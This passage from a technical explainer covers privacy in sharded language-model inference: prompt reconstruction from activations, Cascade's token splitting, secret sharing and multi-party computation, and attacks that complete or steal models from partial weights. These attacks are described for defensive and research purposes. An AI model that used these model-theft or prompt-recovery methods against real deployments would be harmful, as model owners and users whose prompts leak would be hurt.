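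Dong and colleagues also found that noise alone is a poor defence. Adding noise of size 0.01 to the token vectors cut Llama-3-8B's score on a multiple-choice test to below 40% (guessing gives 25%) but barely affected the trained decoder. Enough noise to stop the decoder reduced the model to guessing. Noise added directly to the activations defeated their gradient attack at every noise level they tried, but the decoder was more robust. They recommend protecting the whole computation with cryptography or with hardware that shields data from the machine's owner.

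### Splitting the tokens among nodes

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, who wrote *Hidden No More*, also proposed a defence in *Cascade* (2025), which divides the prompt so that no node receives the activations of every token. Attention is the only step that compares tokens, so one set of nodes can do all the other steps, with each node handling its own group of tokens. A second set computes the attention, with each node handling one pair of groups.

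The partial results combine exactly. For a given token and attention head, let mₖ be the highest attention score in group k, eₖ the sum of exp(score − mₖ) over the group, and uₖ the group's own weighted average of the values. The full attention output is

Σₖ exp(mₖ) eₖ uₖ / Σₖ exp(mₖ) eₖ

The model therefore gives the same answers as before, apart from rounding. Thomas and colleagues report that Cascade is up to 100 times faster than cryptographic methods and sends less than 1/150 as much data.

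Its protection comes from the gaps between the tokens a node receives. Suppose a node receives only the vectors for tokens 3, 5 and 10, and the vocabulary has V tokens. The attacker has to guess the first three tokens together, then the next two, then the last five, which takes up to V³ + V² + V⁵ trials. For Gemma that is about 10²⁷. Thomas and colleagues expect gaps of three tokens to be too large for practically any attacker to search. Gaps also give some protection against a node in an expert-sharded network, which likewise receives only some of the tokens.

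These estimates assume the attacker tries every combination. If a language model could narrow each missing token to about 100 candidates, as in the original attack, a gap of three tokens would take roughly a million trials. An attacker can also learn a lot without recovering every token. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a decoder, trained on 2.68 million examples, that reconstructs the gist of a prompt from a single activation vector of Llama 3.2 1B. Cascade resisted two older attacks that use trained decoders, but it has no cryptographic guarantee against newer ones.

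Cascade also assumes that the nodes follow the protocol and that everyone knows the weights. Each node that processes a group of tokens runs them through every layer, so it needs the whole model, which takes 141 gigabytes for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 at 16 bits. This removes the usual reason for splitting the model and makes the basic design unsuitable for secret weights. One of these nodes picks each new token of the answer, so its operator can read that token. Every layer needs a round trip to the attention nodes, so over the internet Cascade adds about as much delay per token as tensor sharding. If one operator controls enough of the nodes, the gaps close and the original attack works again.

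## How does splitting a model differ from secret sharing?

Cascade hides a prompt only as long as guessing the missing tokens takes too much work, and ordinary sharding gives every operator some of the real weights. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979, gives a stronger guarantee. It turns a secret into several numbers called shares, and anyone with too few shares learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have. Multi-party computation (MPC) lets the holders of the shares run a program on the secret without reconstructing it. The program can be a language model, and some decentralized projects, including Nillion's *Fission*, advertise this.

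### One weight in two shares

Secret sharing uses modular arithmetic. Working modulo 101 means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101, so 138 becomes 37.

Suppose a model's owner wants to share the weight 37 between two parties. The owner picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 82, and gives it to the first party. The second party gets 37 − 82, which is 56 modulo 101. This is called additive secret sharing because the two shares add up to the weight modulo 101.

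The party with 82 can't rule out any weight. If the weight were 0, the other share would be 19. If it were 1, the other share would be 20, and so on up to a weight of 100, where the other share would be 18. The party with 56 can't rule out any weight either, because the owner got 56 by subtracting a random number from the weight, and was just as likely to get 56 from any other weight.

The parties can still compute with the weight. To multiply it by a public input of 3, each party multiplies its own share:

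- 82 × 3 = 246, which is 44 modulo 101
- 56 × 3 = 168, which is 67 modulo 101

The results add up to 111, which is 37 × 3, or 10 modulo 101. Real systems use a far larger modulus, often 2⁶⁴, so that ordinary results don't wrap around like this.

### The guarantee, and Shamir's version

With n parties, the owner picks n − 1 shares at random and chooses the last one so that they all add up to the secret. Any n − 1 of the shares are then just random numbers. In general, take any group of parties below the required size, any two secrets s and s′, and any list of values v. Secret sharing guarantees that

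Pr[the group's shares are v, given secret s] = Pr[the group's shares are v, given secret s′]

The group's shares have the same distribution whatever the secret is.

Additive sharing needs every share to recover the secret, so the secret is lost if one volunteer leaves for good. Shamir's scheme lets the owner choose a threshold t, the number of shares needed to recover the secret. The owner picks a random polynomial f of degree t − 1, modulo a prime, with f(0) equal to the secret, and gives party i the value f(i). Any t points determine the polynomial and therefore the secret, while t − 1 points fit every possible secret equally well.

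With a threshold of two, the polynomial is a straight line. To share a weight of 37 among three parties modulo 101, the owner might pick f(x) = 37 + 20x, which gives shares of 57, 77 and 97. The first two parties can recover the weight as 2 × 57 − 77 = 37, as can any other pair using their own shares. The first party alone has only one point, and exactly one line joins that point to each of the 101 possible weights.

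### Why a layer shard is not a share

A layer shard is a piece of the model itself, with no randomness added, so a node would receive a different shard if the model were different. Each additional shard gives an attacker more of the model, and there is no threshold below which the attacker has nothing. The attacker may not even need the last shards, since replacements for missing layers can sometimes be trained. In Shamir's scheme, an attacker who is one share short has no information about the secret, and so has nothing to train from.

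Tensor sharding looks more like additive sharing, because the nodes' partial results add up to the layer's output, Z = Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂. But B₁ and B₂ are halves of the real matrix B, with no random numbers added. To share B additively, the owner would generate a random matrix R of the same size, then give R to one node and B − R to the other.

### Multiplying two secret numbers

In the example above, both parties knew the input. If a customer wants the prompt kept secret as well, the parties have to multiply a shared input x by a shared weight w. Written out in shares, the product is

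(x₁ + x₂)(w₁ + w₂) = x₁w₁ + x₁w₂ + x₂w₁ + x₂w₂

Neither party can compute the middle two terms alone, because each term combines one party's share with the other's. The standard solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c, all shared between the parties in advance. *SecureRouter* (2026) is one of many systems that use it. The parties do the following:

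1. They compute and reveal e = x − a and d = w − b. Because a and b are random, e and d say nothing about x and w.
2. Each party combines e and d with its own shares of a, b and c, using the identity xw = c + eb + ad + ed. Only one party adds the last term.

Here is the earlier multiplication with the input secret too, again modulo 101.

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 82 | 56 | 37 |
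| Input x | 50 | 54 | 3 |
| Random a | 63 | 58 | 20 |
| Random b | 11 | 34 | 45 |
| Product c = ab | 70 | 22 | 92 |
| Share of the result | 20 | 91 | 10 |

The parties reveal e = 84 and d = 93. Working modulo 101, party 1 computes 70 + 84 × 11 + 63 × 93 + 84 × 93, which is 20, and party 2 computes 22 + 84 × 34 + 58 × 93, which is 91. The identity also works for matrices, so the parties need only one exchange per matrix product.

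The parties need new random numbers each time they multiply new values. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) explains that using a mask twice would reveal the difference between the two values it hides. Many systems also assume that a trusted dealer produces the triples, and that dealer could help either party unmask everything.

Three servers can multiply shared numbers without triples. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) splits each number into three additive shares and gives each server two of them. At least one server then holds both shares in every pair they need to multiply. Each server adds up its products, masks the total and sends it to a neighbour. However, any two servers can together recover the secret.

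### Running a transformer on shares

PUMA applies secret sharing to a whole language model. The model's owner splits the weights into shares, the customer does the same with the prompt, and both send their shares to three servers. At each layer, the servers use their shares of the weights and of the previous layer's output to compute shares of the new output.

The first problem is the embedding table. Servers normally use the token number to look up a row, but here that number is secret. Instead, they compare it with every entry in the vocabulary. This gives a secret-shared list with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else, which they multiply by the secret-shared table to get the row. For Llama 3, this would take 128,256 comparisons for each token in the prompt.

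Linear layers multiply secret-shared activations by secret-shared weights, so the servers can use the multiplication method above. They store fractions as whole numbers (with 18 binary digits after the point in PUMA) and have to cut off the extra digits after each multiplication. If the weights were public, each server could multiply its shares of the activations by them without communicating with the other servers. Attention would still require multiplying secrets by each other, because queries, keys and values all depend on the prompt.

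The remaining operations are much harder because they depend on how large a number is, which a share doesn't reveal. Even checking whether a secret-shared number is negative requires its own protocol.

Softmax turns attention scores into proportions that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum. PUMA's servers first find the largest score by comparing secret-shared values, then subtract it from every score so that each result x is negative. They approximate exp(x) as 0 when x is below −14 and as (1 + x/32)³² otherwise, which takes five squarings. Then they compute one reciprocal for the whole row and multiply each entry by it, which takes less computation than dividing every entry.

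PUMA also approximates GeLU, a common activation function, in pieces. It uses 0 for inputs below −4, a cubic polynomial from −4 to −1.95, a degree-six polynomial from −1.95 to 3, and the input itself above 3. The servers have to evaluate all the pieces and multiply each by a secret 0 or 1, since computing only the relevant piece would reveal the input's range. Normalization, which rescales each vector, also requires them to compute an inverse square root. At the end, the servers send their shares of the result to the customer, who adds them up.

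These approximations cost very little accuracy. On three language-understanding tasks, the scores of three models under PUMA stayed within 0.011 of their normal scores.

### Where the time goes

Matrix products account for most of the work in ordinary inference, but softmax, activation functions and normalization take a larger share under MPC. *MPCache* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured GPT-2 with 512 tokens of text and found that attention took up most of the time and traffic, mainly because of softmax. Ignoring tokens that hardly affect the answer cut the time per token by up to half. However, picking those tokens is itself slow and data-intensive when their positions are secret. In the paper's example, the standard method took 4.8 seconds and 416 megabytes of traffic, and grouping neighbouring tokens reduced this to 0.07 seconds and about 1 megabyte.

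Newer systems perform the difficult operations much faster. *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* reports speedups of more than fivefold for softmax and about twofold for the normalization and activation functions that Llama models use.

FuseFSS relies on function secret sharing, in which a dealer prepares a pair of keys for each operation in advance. The two servers reveal the sum of the input and a random mask, and each uses its key to compute a share of the answer without further messages. Ma and colleagues compared FuseFSS with SIGMA, an earlier system of the same kind, on the small model BERT-base. The operations they targeted took 56% of the running time in SIGMA and 42% in FuseFSS. Matrix products are therefore taking up a larger share of the running time again, and they require more computation as models grow.

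### Every party stores a full-size copy

Each party needs a share of every weight, so its shares take up at least as much space as the model. In practice they take up more, because systems like PUMA use 64-bit numbers where ordinary inference uses 16 bits or fewer. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, one 64-bit share of each weight would take 565 gigabytes. A PUMA server holds two shares of each weight, so it would need 1.13 terabytes, compared with 17 gigabytes for a pipeline node with ten layers.

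A volunteer network needs each added node to reduce how much the others store. Splitting a model into a pipeline does this, but adding a party to an MPC protocol creates another full-size set of shares and can also slow down the computation. In tests on small networks, *Federated Inference* (2026) found that inference took longer with more parties, even without network delay.

A network could combine the two methods by giving each stage of the pipeline to its own group of three servers. With ten layers per stage, each server would store about 137 gigabytes. However, the operators of two servers in the same group could collude to recover that stage's ten layers.

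Packed secret sharing reduces storage differently, by hiding k numbers in one polynomial, so each party stores one number for every k weights. If t parties must learn nothing, recovering everything takes t + k parties, and groups between those sizes can learn something. Li, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Scalable Honest-majority MPC for Machine Learning from Mixed Secret Sharings*, treat packing as an alternative to ordinary Shamir protocols, which need a lot of communication. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tests packing with 11 to 63 parties, which is closer to the size of a volunteer network, though all the parties ran on 11 cloud servers.

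### How slow is it?

PUMA was the first system to run a 7-billion-weight language model under MPC. With a prompt of eight tokens, LLaMA-7B took 200 seconds to produce the first token and another 164 seconds to produce the second. The three servers each had a terabyte of memory, and the round-trip delay between them was only 0.1 milliseconds.

The table compares PUMA with more recent systems. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) collects the figures for SIGMA and BumbleBee. A pass is one run through the model, which produces one new token.

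| System | Model | What is secret | Time | Traffic | Single-use keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | LLaMA-7B | Weights and prompt | 200 s for the first token, 164 s for the second | 1.8 GB, then 2.1 GB | None |
| SIGMA (2024) | 7 to 13 billion weights | Weights and prompt | 23–38 s per pass | 12–19 GB | 255–419 GB |
| BumbleBee (2025) | LLaMA-7B | Weights and prompt | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB | None |
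| FuseFSS (2026) | LLaMA-7B, 16–64 tokens | Prompt only | 5.6–8.9 s per pass | Not reported | 69–134 GB |
| FuseFSS (2026) | Llama-3.1-8B, 16–64 tokens | Prompt only | 6.2–10.6 s per pass | Not reported | 83–160 GB |

These rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the systems make different security assumptions and the times for SIGMA and FuseFSS don't include the time spent making and delivering the keys. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs among 62 published systems and found only one pair with directly comparable results.

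FuseFSS treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise, so its times don't measure the overhead of hiding a model. A study of a much smaller model, *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026), gives some idea of that overhead. With the weights and both inputs secret, each server sent 41.5 megabytes per sample. With only one input secret, this fell to 0.5 megabytes, although part of the reduction came from redesigning the model.

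The keys are a serious obstacle for a network of home computers. Each pass uses them up, and sending 160 gigabytes of new ones over a 100-megabit connection takes about three and a half hours.

Secret sharing also adds much more delay than splitting a model. For BERT-large, which has 24 layers, Ma and colleagues measured 3 seconds per pass and projected 23 seconds on a network with a 4-millisecond round trip. Their projections imply about 2,230 exchanges between the two servers. At the 50-millisecond one-way delay assumed earlier for volunteers' machines, those exchanges alone would take nearly four minutes. If the number of exchanges grew in proportion to the number of layers, an 80-layer model would need about 12 minutes per token, compared with 0.45 seconds of delay for the eight-node pipeline.

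Das and colleagues found that the largest dense model run with full protection has 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. One mixture-of-experts system reached 16.4 billion but used only about 2.8 billion per token, and another system reached 70 billion by encrypting only part of the computation. For a fully protected 70-billion-weight model, they project between two minutes and several hours per token, depending on the method, compared with tens of milliseconds for an unprotected model. The interactive methods would send 18 to 58 gigabytes per token, which would take 24 to 77 minutes at 100 megabits per second. These projections are extrapolations to models five times larger than any they had data for, but even if the true figures were half as large, the methods would be too slow for chat.

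### Secret from whom?

Of the 62 systems, 49 protect both the prompt and the weights, but they often protect the weights only from the customer. In two-party systems such as BumbleBee, the model's owner runs one side with the unencrypted weights and the customer runs the other. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that all the cryptographic methods it covers need the provider to run the protocol. A stranger who ran the provider's side of a system like BumbleBee would have the whole model. A network of untrusted nodes needs PUMA's arrangement, where the servers hold only shares.

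Homomorphic encryption, which lets a single server compute on encrypted data, usually has the same limitation. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), the server never sees the prompt but holds all the weights unencrypted.

MPC also offers no protection if one person runs enough of the parties, because that person then has enough shares to recover everything. Most systems (55 of the 62) further assume that every party follows the protocol, which is a risky assumption when the parties are strangers paid to take part. In the first example, if the second party reported 68 instead of 67, the customer would get 11 instead of 10 and have no way to tell. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-party system that stays secure when a party cheats. The paper reports speeds on BERT and GPT-2 similar to or better than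 those of systems without this protection, but both models are tiny by current standards.

Even a perfect protocol gives the customer an answer, which carries information about the model. In the toy example, a customer who knows that the input was 3 and the result 10 can work out that the weight is 37. A language model's answers reveal its weights far less directly, but a customer can still train an imitation on those answers. Dong, Lu and colleagues state that PUMA does not defend against attacks based on its outputs. The architecture and the length of the prompt usually remain visible too.

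### Shares in storage

A model's owner can also use secret sharing only to store the weights. It takes less storage to encrypt the weights, keep the encrypted file anywhere, and split only the key into shares, since the key is a few dozen bytes long. Someone who steals one disk, or fewer shares of the key than the threshold, then can't read the model.

This protection ends when the model runs. Some machine has to gather enough shares, rebuild the weights and keep them in memory, where its operator can copy them. A network could limit how much each operator can copy by having each node rebuild only the layers it runs, but that node would then hold an ordinary layer shard. The protection a network gets from "secret-sharing" its model therefore depends on whether any node rebuilds the weights before using them.

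The table compares the three methods for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.

| | Layer sharding, eight nodes | Stored shares, rebuilt before use | MPC on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A node stores | Ten real layers, 17 GB | A share of every weight, about 141 GB, or a share of the key | A share of every weight, 565 GB (1.13 TB in PUMA's scheme) |
| One operator learns about the weights | Everything in those ten layers | Nothing from the share; everything on the machine that rebuilds them | Nothing beyond the architecture and what the answers reveal |
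| One operator learns about prompts | Usually the full text, if the weights are public | The full text, on the machine that runs the model | Little more than the length |
| Needed for the whole model | All eight shards, or fewer if an attacker can train the rest | The threshold number of shares, or the one machine that rebuilds it | The threshold number of shares, which is two servers in PUMA |
| If a node leaves for good | The network needs another copy of its layers | Shamir shares survive; additive shares do not | The same, if the protocol can continue with fewer parties |
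| Speed | 0.45 seconds of network delay per token | Normal once the weights are in memory | Minutes to hours per token, by projection |

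## What is model completion, and how is its difficulty measured?

An attacker who lacks part of a model can try to train a replacement for it, unlike someone who lacks a share of a secret. Researchers call this model completion, and its difficulty limits how much protection a network can get from splitting a model.

### Splitting a model to share control of it

Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the model completion problem in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018). They wanted several parties to own a model jointly, so that nobody could run or train it without everyone's consent. If Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the others, either can stop the model by refusing to compute. During training, Alice sends her layer's activations to Bob. He finishes the computation, measures the error and sends back the information Alice needs to correct her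 layer.

MPC and homomorphic encryption already offered joint control with far stronger guarantees, but both were too slow for training large networks. Martic and colleagues cited slowdowns of more than 24 times for MPC and more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption, with MPC also requiring over 16 bytes of traffic for every multiplication. Splitting the network adds little overhead to ordinary training. However, Bob can train a first layer of his own, so Alice's veto holds him back by at most the effort that would take.

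### The problem and the metric

A trained model's weights θ consist of a part θ¹ that the attacker has and a part θ² that is missing. The attacker fills in θ² with random numbers and trains until the model's loss on test data is no higher than the original's. The loss is the share of wrong answers for an image classifier and the negative of the average score for a game-playing agent.

Martic and colleagues also counted partial recovery. If ℓ₀ is the loss of the untrained model and ℓ* is the best loss the original training achieved, then the target for recovering a fraction α of the improvement is

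ℓ(α) = αℓ* + (1 − α)ℓ₀

Suppose a classifier gets nearly 100% of images wrong before training and 30% wrong after. Recovering 90% of the improvement means reaching an error rate of 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 100 = 37%.

Let C(ℓ) be the number of steps the original training took to reach loss ℓ, and C′(ℓ) the number the attacker needs using retraining method T′. The hardness of completion is the expected ratio of the two for the best available method:

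hardness(α) = inf over T′ of E[C′(ℓ(α)) / C(ℓ(α))]

If the original training reached 37% after 50,000 steps and the attacker reaches it in 5,000, the hardness at that level is 0.1. A hardness of 0 would mean that the attacker needed no training to make up for the missing part. Hardness can't exceed 1, because the attacker can always discard the stolen weights and train from scratch.

Both counts in the ratio refer to the same target. A hardness of 0.1 at α = 0.9 therefore means that completion takes a tenth of the training originally needed to reach that target, which may be much less than a tenth of the full training run. Long and colleagues use a similar measure for language models, comparing the computation needed to repair mismatched pieces with that needed to train from scratch.

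Nobody can try every retraining method, so experiments can only give an upper limit on how hard model completion is. Martic and colleagues tried four methods: training all the weights together, freezing the known weights and training only the replacements, making the missing layer bigger, and initializing it with different kinds of random numbers. Training all the weights together usually worked best. They thought much faster methods probably existed.

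### What the 2018 experiments found

Martic and colleagues tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. They also tested three agents that learned to play by trial and error: A3C and Rainbow on Atari games, and IMPALA on DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments. In each run, they trained a model, reset one layer or block to random values and retrained. The attacker had everything else, including the full training data or the game itself.

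The table gives the range across the parts they reset, using the median of repeated runs and the better method for each part.

| Model | Hardness of recovering half the improvement | Hardness of full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.06–0.18 | 0.39–0.44 |
| ResNet50 | 0.02–0.09 | 0.34–0.36 |
| A3C | 0.06–0.42 | 0.11–0.66 |
| Rainbow, without the original agent's stored experience | 0.49–0.58 | 0.70–0.71 |
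| Rainbow, with it | 0.25–0.34 | 0.39–0.52 |
| IMPALA | 0.28–0.62 | 0.39–0.51 |

Martic and colleagues reported that full recovery took about 40% of the original training in many settings, which could be prohibitive for a model that took months to train. But the figures for the image classifiers are suspiciously uniform, perhaps because of the training schedules. These networks often improve suddenly when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, drops. AlexNet's original schedule first lowered the rate after 60,000 batches of images and its retraining schedule after 30,000, and at α = 0.9 the hardness was exactly 0.5 for every layer. ResNet50's retraining schedule lowered the rate at batch 20,000 of 60,000, and full recovery took about 35% of the original training whichever part was missing. An attacker might well have recovered the model faster by lowering the rate earlier.

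### Which layers were hard to replace

The number of missing weights had little effect on how hard they were to replace. AlexNet's layers range from 35,000 to 16.8 million weights, yet they were about equally hard to replace. Versions of AlexNet with 7 million and 55 million weights did not differ significantly in difficulty either. In A3C, the first layer has only 0.6% of the weights but was the hardest to replace, at 0.66. The difficulty was 0.33 for the layer with 93% of the weights and 0.11 for the small output that estimates the agent's future score.

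A3C's early layers may have been hard to replace because every later layer depends on them. When the first layer is random, the later ones receive meaningless input, and their corrections during retraining may be misleading too. The effect was much weaker in AlexNet and Rainbow, and Martic and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Recovering 90% of ResNet50's improvement took 2 to 15% of the original effort, compared with 50% for AlexNet. ResNet50's layers add to a running total, as a language model's do. Martic and colleagues suggested that this design spreads the model's knowledge across many layers, so losing one does less damage. Because language models share this design, the ResNet50 result is the most relevant of the 2018 results to sharded inference.

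All these experiments removed whole layers, as in pipeline sharding. Martic and colleagues expected that a slice missing from every layer, as in tensor sharding, would be easier to replace, but did not test this. They cited dropout, which switches off random parts of each layer during training so that the network learns to work without them.

### Why game-playing agents were harder

Resetting one layer of a game-playing agent ruins its play. Because the agent generates its training data by playing, it then stops reaching the situations from which it could relearn good moves and has to explore the game again. An image classifier doesn't have this problem because its training data stays the same however badly it performs.

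The Rainbow experiments support this explanation. Rainbow keeps its last million moves and their results in a memory called a replay buffer. When the attacker also had the trained agent's buffer, the hardness of replacing the second layer fell from 0.70 to 0.39, about the same as for AlexNet. Stolen records of a model's operation can therefore make a missing layer much easier to replace. The pattern has exceptions, since several of A3C's later layers were easier to replace than any layer of AlexNet.

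The 2018 set-up helped the attacker by providing the full training data and leaving out only one layer. Few node operators would have a company's full training data, and a real attacker might lack many layers. However, Martic and colleagues gave the attacker no activations from the original model, which operators see all the time, and no similar public model to start from.

### Hiding only part of a model in protected hardware

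A public starting model made completion much easier. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) studied models on phones and other devices whose owners might want to copy them. One way to prevent copying is to run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data secret from the machine's owner. Running a whole model in a TEE could make it up to 50 times slower, so several designs hid only some of the weights there and left the rest on an ordinary graphics processor. Their developers assumed that the exposed weights would be of little use by themselves.

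Zhang and colleagues tested five such designs. Their attacker started with a public model of the same or an equivalent architecture and copied the exposed weights into it. The attacker then trained it on the protected model's answers to queries, using fewer than 1% as many queries as there were training examples. The table shows the accuracy of the copies for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. The last column shows accuracy as a multiple of what the attacker achieved when the TEE hid everything, averaged over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

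| Design | What the TEE hides | Copy's accuracy | Average multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything hidden | The whole model | 15.4% | 1.00 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers; the others are rescaled | 79.3% | 3.76 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 74.8% | 3.91 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 70.1% | 3.92 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 78.0% | 4.03 |
| ShadowNet | The nonlinear steps; the other layers are disguised | 78.5% | 4.28 |
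| Nothing hidden | Nothing | 81.6% | 4.28 |

Hiding more layers helped only when the TEE hid nearly all of them. To bring the copies down to the level of a fully hidden model, the designs had to move between 82% and 95% of the computation into the TEE on average, and often all of it. The amount needed varied unpredictably between models and datasets.

Zhang and colleagues attributed the weakness to owners training all of a public model on private data before deciding which parts to hide. By then, every layer contained something private. The researchers' alternative, TEESlice, leaves the public model's weights unchanged and puts everything learned from private data into small added pieces, which stay in the TEE. Only 5% of the computation had to run there, and attackers' copies were 1.23 times as accurate as copies made when the whole model was hidden. The method depends on a public model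 that can already handle most of the task, so it offers little to a company whose own model is much better than any public one.

These were small image classifiers, but later work has found the same weakness in small language models. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, examined designs that disguise weights outside the TEE by reordering, rescaling or masking them. Most of each matrix's structure survives these changes, so an attacker can match it to the public model the owner started from. Across four language and vision models of up to 1.5 billion weights, the attacker's copies averaged about 90% accuracy, compared with 91% when nothing was hidden and 63% when everything was. Zhou and colleagues also proposed a stronger disguise that brought the copies down to the 63% level, but they did not test it against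 an attack designed to break it.

### Copying a model from its shared layers

The same problem arises when owners share layers deliberately. In model merging, several owners combine the weights of models trained for different tasks into one model that can do them all. In partial merging, each owner contributes only the earlier layers and keeps the later ones private. In *An Empirical Study on the Resilience of Partial Merging* (ICML 2026), Wu, Hao and Lim tested whether another participant could replace the private layers.

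In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker froze the shared layers (75% of the model by default) and trained substitutes for the rest until the outputs matched the victim's on about 100 queries. They varied whether the attacker knew the victim's own shared layers, the structure of the private layers, and some of the victim's data. They counted an attack as successful if the copy was more accurate than the merged model on the victim's task.

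On a texture-recognition task with the smallest model, the copy reached only 2% accuracy, no better than guessing, when the attacker knew neither the shared layers nor the structure of the private ones. Accuracy rose to 37% when the attacker knew the shared layers, and to 85% when the attacker also knew the private layers' structure. Knowing the structure helped so much because it let the attacker start from the public model's version of the missing layers. The attack succeeded in five of six combinations of task and model when the attacker knew both, and in none when the attacker knew only the shared layers.

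The success criterion is fairly lenient, because merging had already reduced accuracy on that texture task to 53%. The results were also erratic. Adding some of the victim's data cut the copy's accuracy on the same task from 85% to 63%, and the largest model resisted completion on one task but not the other.

### The same weights, or a model that works as well

All the attacks above aim for functional recovery, which means a model that performs as well as the original, whatever its weights. Exact recovery means finding the original weights. The two differ because many sets of weights compute the same function. In the feed-forward network Z = f(XA)B, an attacker can reorder the columns of A and the rows of B in the same way without changing Z. A network of width 28,672, as in the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, has 28,672! such orderings. An attacker can't tell from the inputs and outputs which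 one the owner has, and doesn't need to know it to use the model.

Exact recovery can also require many more recordings than making an equally accurate copy. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who infers weights from recordings of a chip's power consumption, with no measurement noise. For an eight-layer image classifier, 5,000 recordings were enough for a copy as accurate as the original. They found that exact extraction may take more than 150,000 recordings, even for simple networks. Small errors in the weights often disappeared when the network rounded its results or set negative values to zero.

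Even 200,000 recordings were too few to extract all 21 layers of ResNet-18. Qaiss and colleagues then used model completion, which meant keeping the layers they had recovered, resetting the others and retraining. The more layers they kept, the less training data they needed to come within about one percentage point of the original's accuracy. A node operator would have an advantage because they could read the weights in their shard directly, without taking any measurements.

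Exact recovery of a model's weights is sometimes feasible when a close relative of the model is public. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructs the weights from a disguised version of the model and the public model it was derived from, without querying the victim.

A functional copy may behave differently from the original. Two classifiers that are each right 84% of the time could disagree on as many as 32% of inputs. Under the 2018 metric, one would count as a full recovery of the other, because the metric compares only average test performance. Likewise, a completed model that matches the original on a benchmark could lack abilities the benchmark doesn't cover.

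## How much of a language model can be rebuilt when some layers are missing?

An attacker who has all but the last layer of a language model can rebuild most of its abilities with a little training. The first layers are much harder to replace. Results for the middle layers conflict, partly because some of the tested attacks were weak. The theft experiments cover models of up to 70 billion weights, but their attackers trained on very little data, so the results are better evidence about cheap attacks than about well-funded ones.

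### Why a model can work without some of its layers

If hₗ is a token's vector in the residual stream after layer l, and fₗ(hₗ₋₁) is the adjustment that the layer adds, then

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

An attacker who lacks layer l can skip it and pass hₗ₋₁ straight to the next layer. Each layer adds an adjustment to a running total, so hₗ₋₁ is missing only layer l's adjustment and still contains those from all the earlier layers. In a network without a running total, skipping a layer would give the next layer a kind of input it was not trained on.

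Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, removed pairs of layers from four models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights and measured the damage in about 53,000 of the resulting versions. Each model had 14 to 20 pairs, and three to five of them were critical, meaning that removing one more than doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The critical pairs were usually the first ones.

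Damage from removing the other groups of layers added up faster when the groups were close together. When four or more groups were removed, perplexity was 18% to 588% higher for a single continuous block than for the best scattered set. A missing pipeline stage is a continuous block, so an attacker who simply skips it faces close to the worst kind of gap.

Perplexity can also hide the loss of particular skills. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) removed one layer at a time from three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The models could still summarize text after most of these removals, but their scores on maths and coding problems dropped sharply when certain layers were removed, and these layers differed between models. Without some of its middle layers, Llama 3.1 8B got worse even at sums like (7 + 5) − 6.

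*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that removing middle layers disturbed later computation the most. Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Output-Aware Block Influence* that a layer that barely changes the vector can still matter a great deal to the layers after it. Middle layers are therefore easier to do without than the first ones, but they aren't useless.

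### An attacker who has everything except a few layers

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, studied companies that let customers run a model on their own computers. The company hides a few layers in protected hardware and leaves the rest open for the customer to adapt. A customer trying to steal the model is in much the same position as someone who has collected all but one of the shards of a network's model.

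The attacker knows the whole architecture and has the weights of the open layers. They can send prompts and see both the model's answers and the vectors that the hidden layers produce. They fill the hidden layers with random numbers and then train in one of three ways:

- They train all the layers on the model's answers.
- They train only the replacement layers on those answers and freeze the rest.
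- They train the replacement layers to reproduce the hidden layers' output vectors, without using the rest of the model.

The basic attack set had 51,000 examples. Half were practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and half came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. The attacked models were Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion weights), Phi-2 (2.7 billion), Mistral-7B, Llama2-7B and Llama2-70B.

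Huang and colleagues measured success by the distillation ratio, which is the copy's expected benchmark score divided by the original's:

R = E[s(copy)] / E[s(original)]

The table gives the average ratio over 16 benchmarks for four of the models when the attacker trained all the layers. SOLID, the researchers' method for choosing which layers to hide, picked the first layer or the first two.

| Model | Last layer hidden | First layers hidden | Everything hidden |
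|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 77.9% | 21.9% (2 of 80 layers) | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 86.5% | 25.3% (1 of 32) | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7% | 22.5% (1 of 32) | 22.8% |
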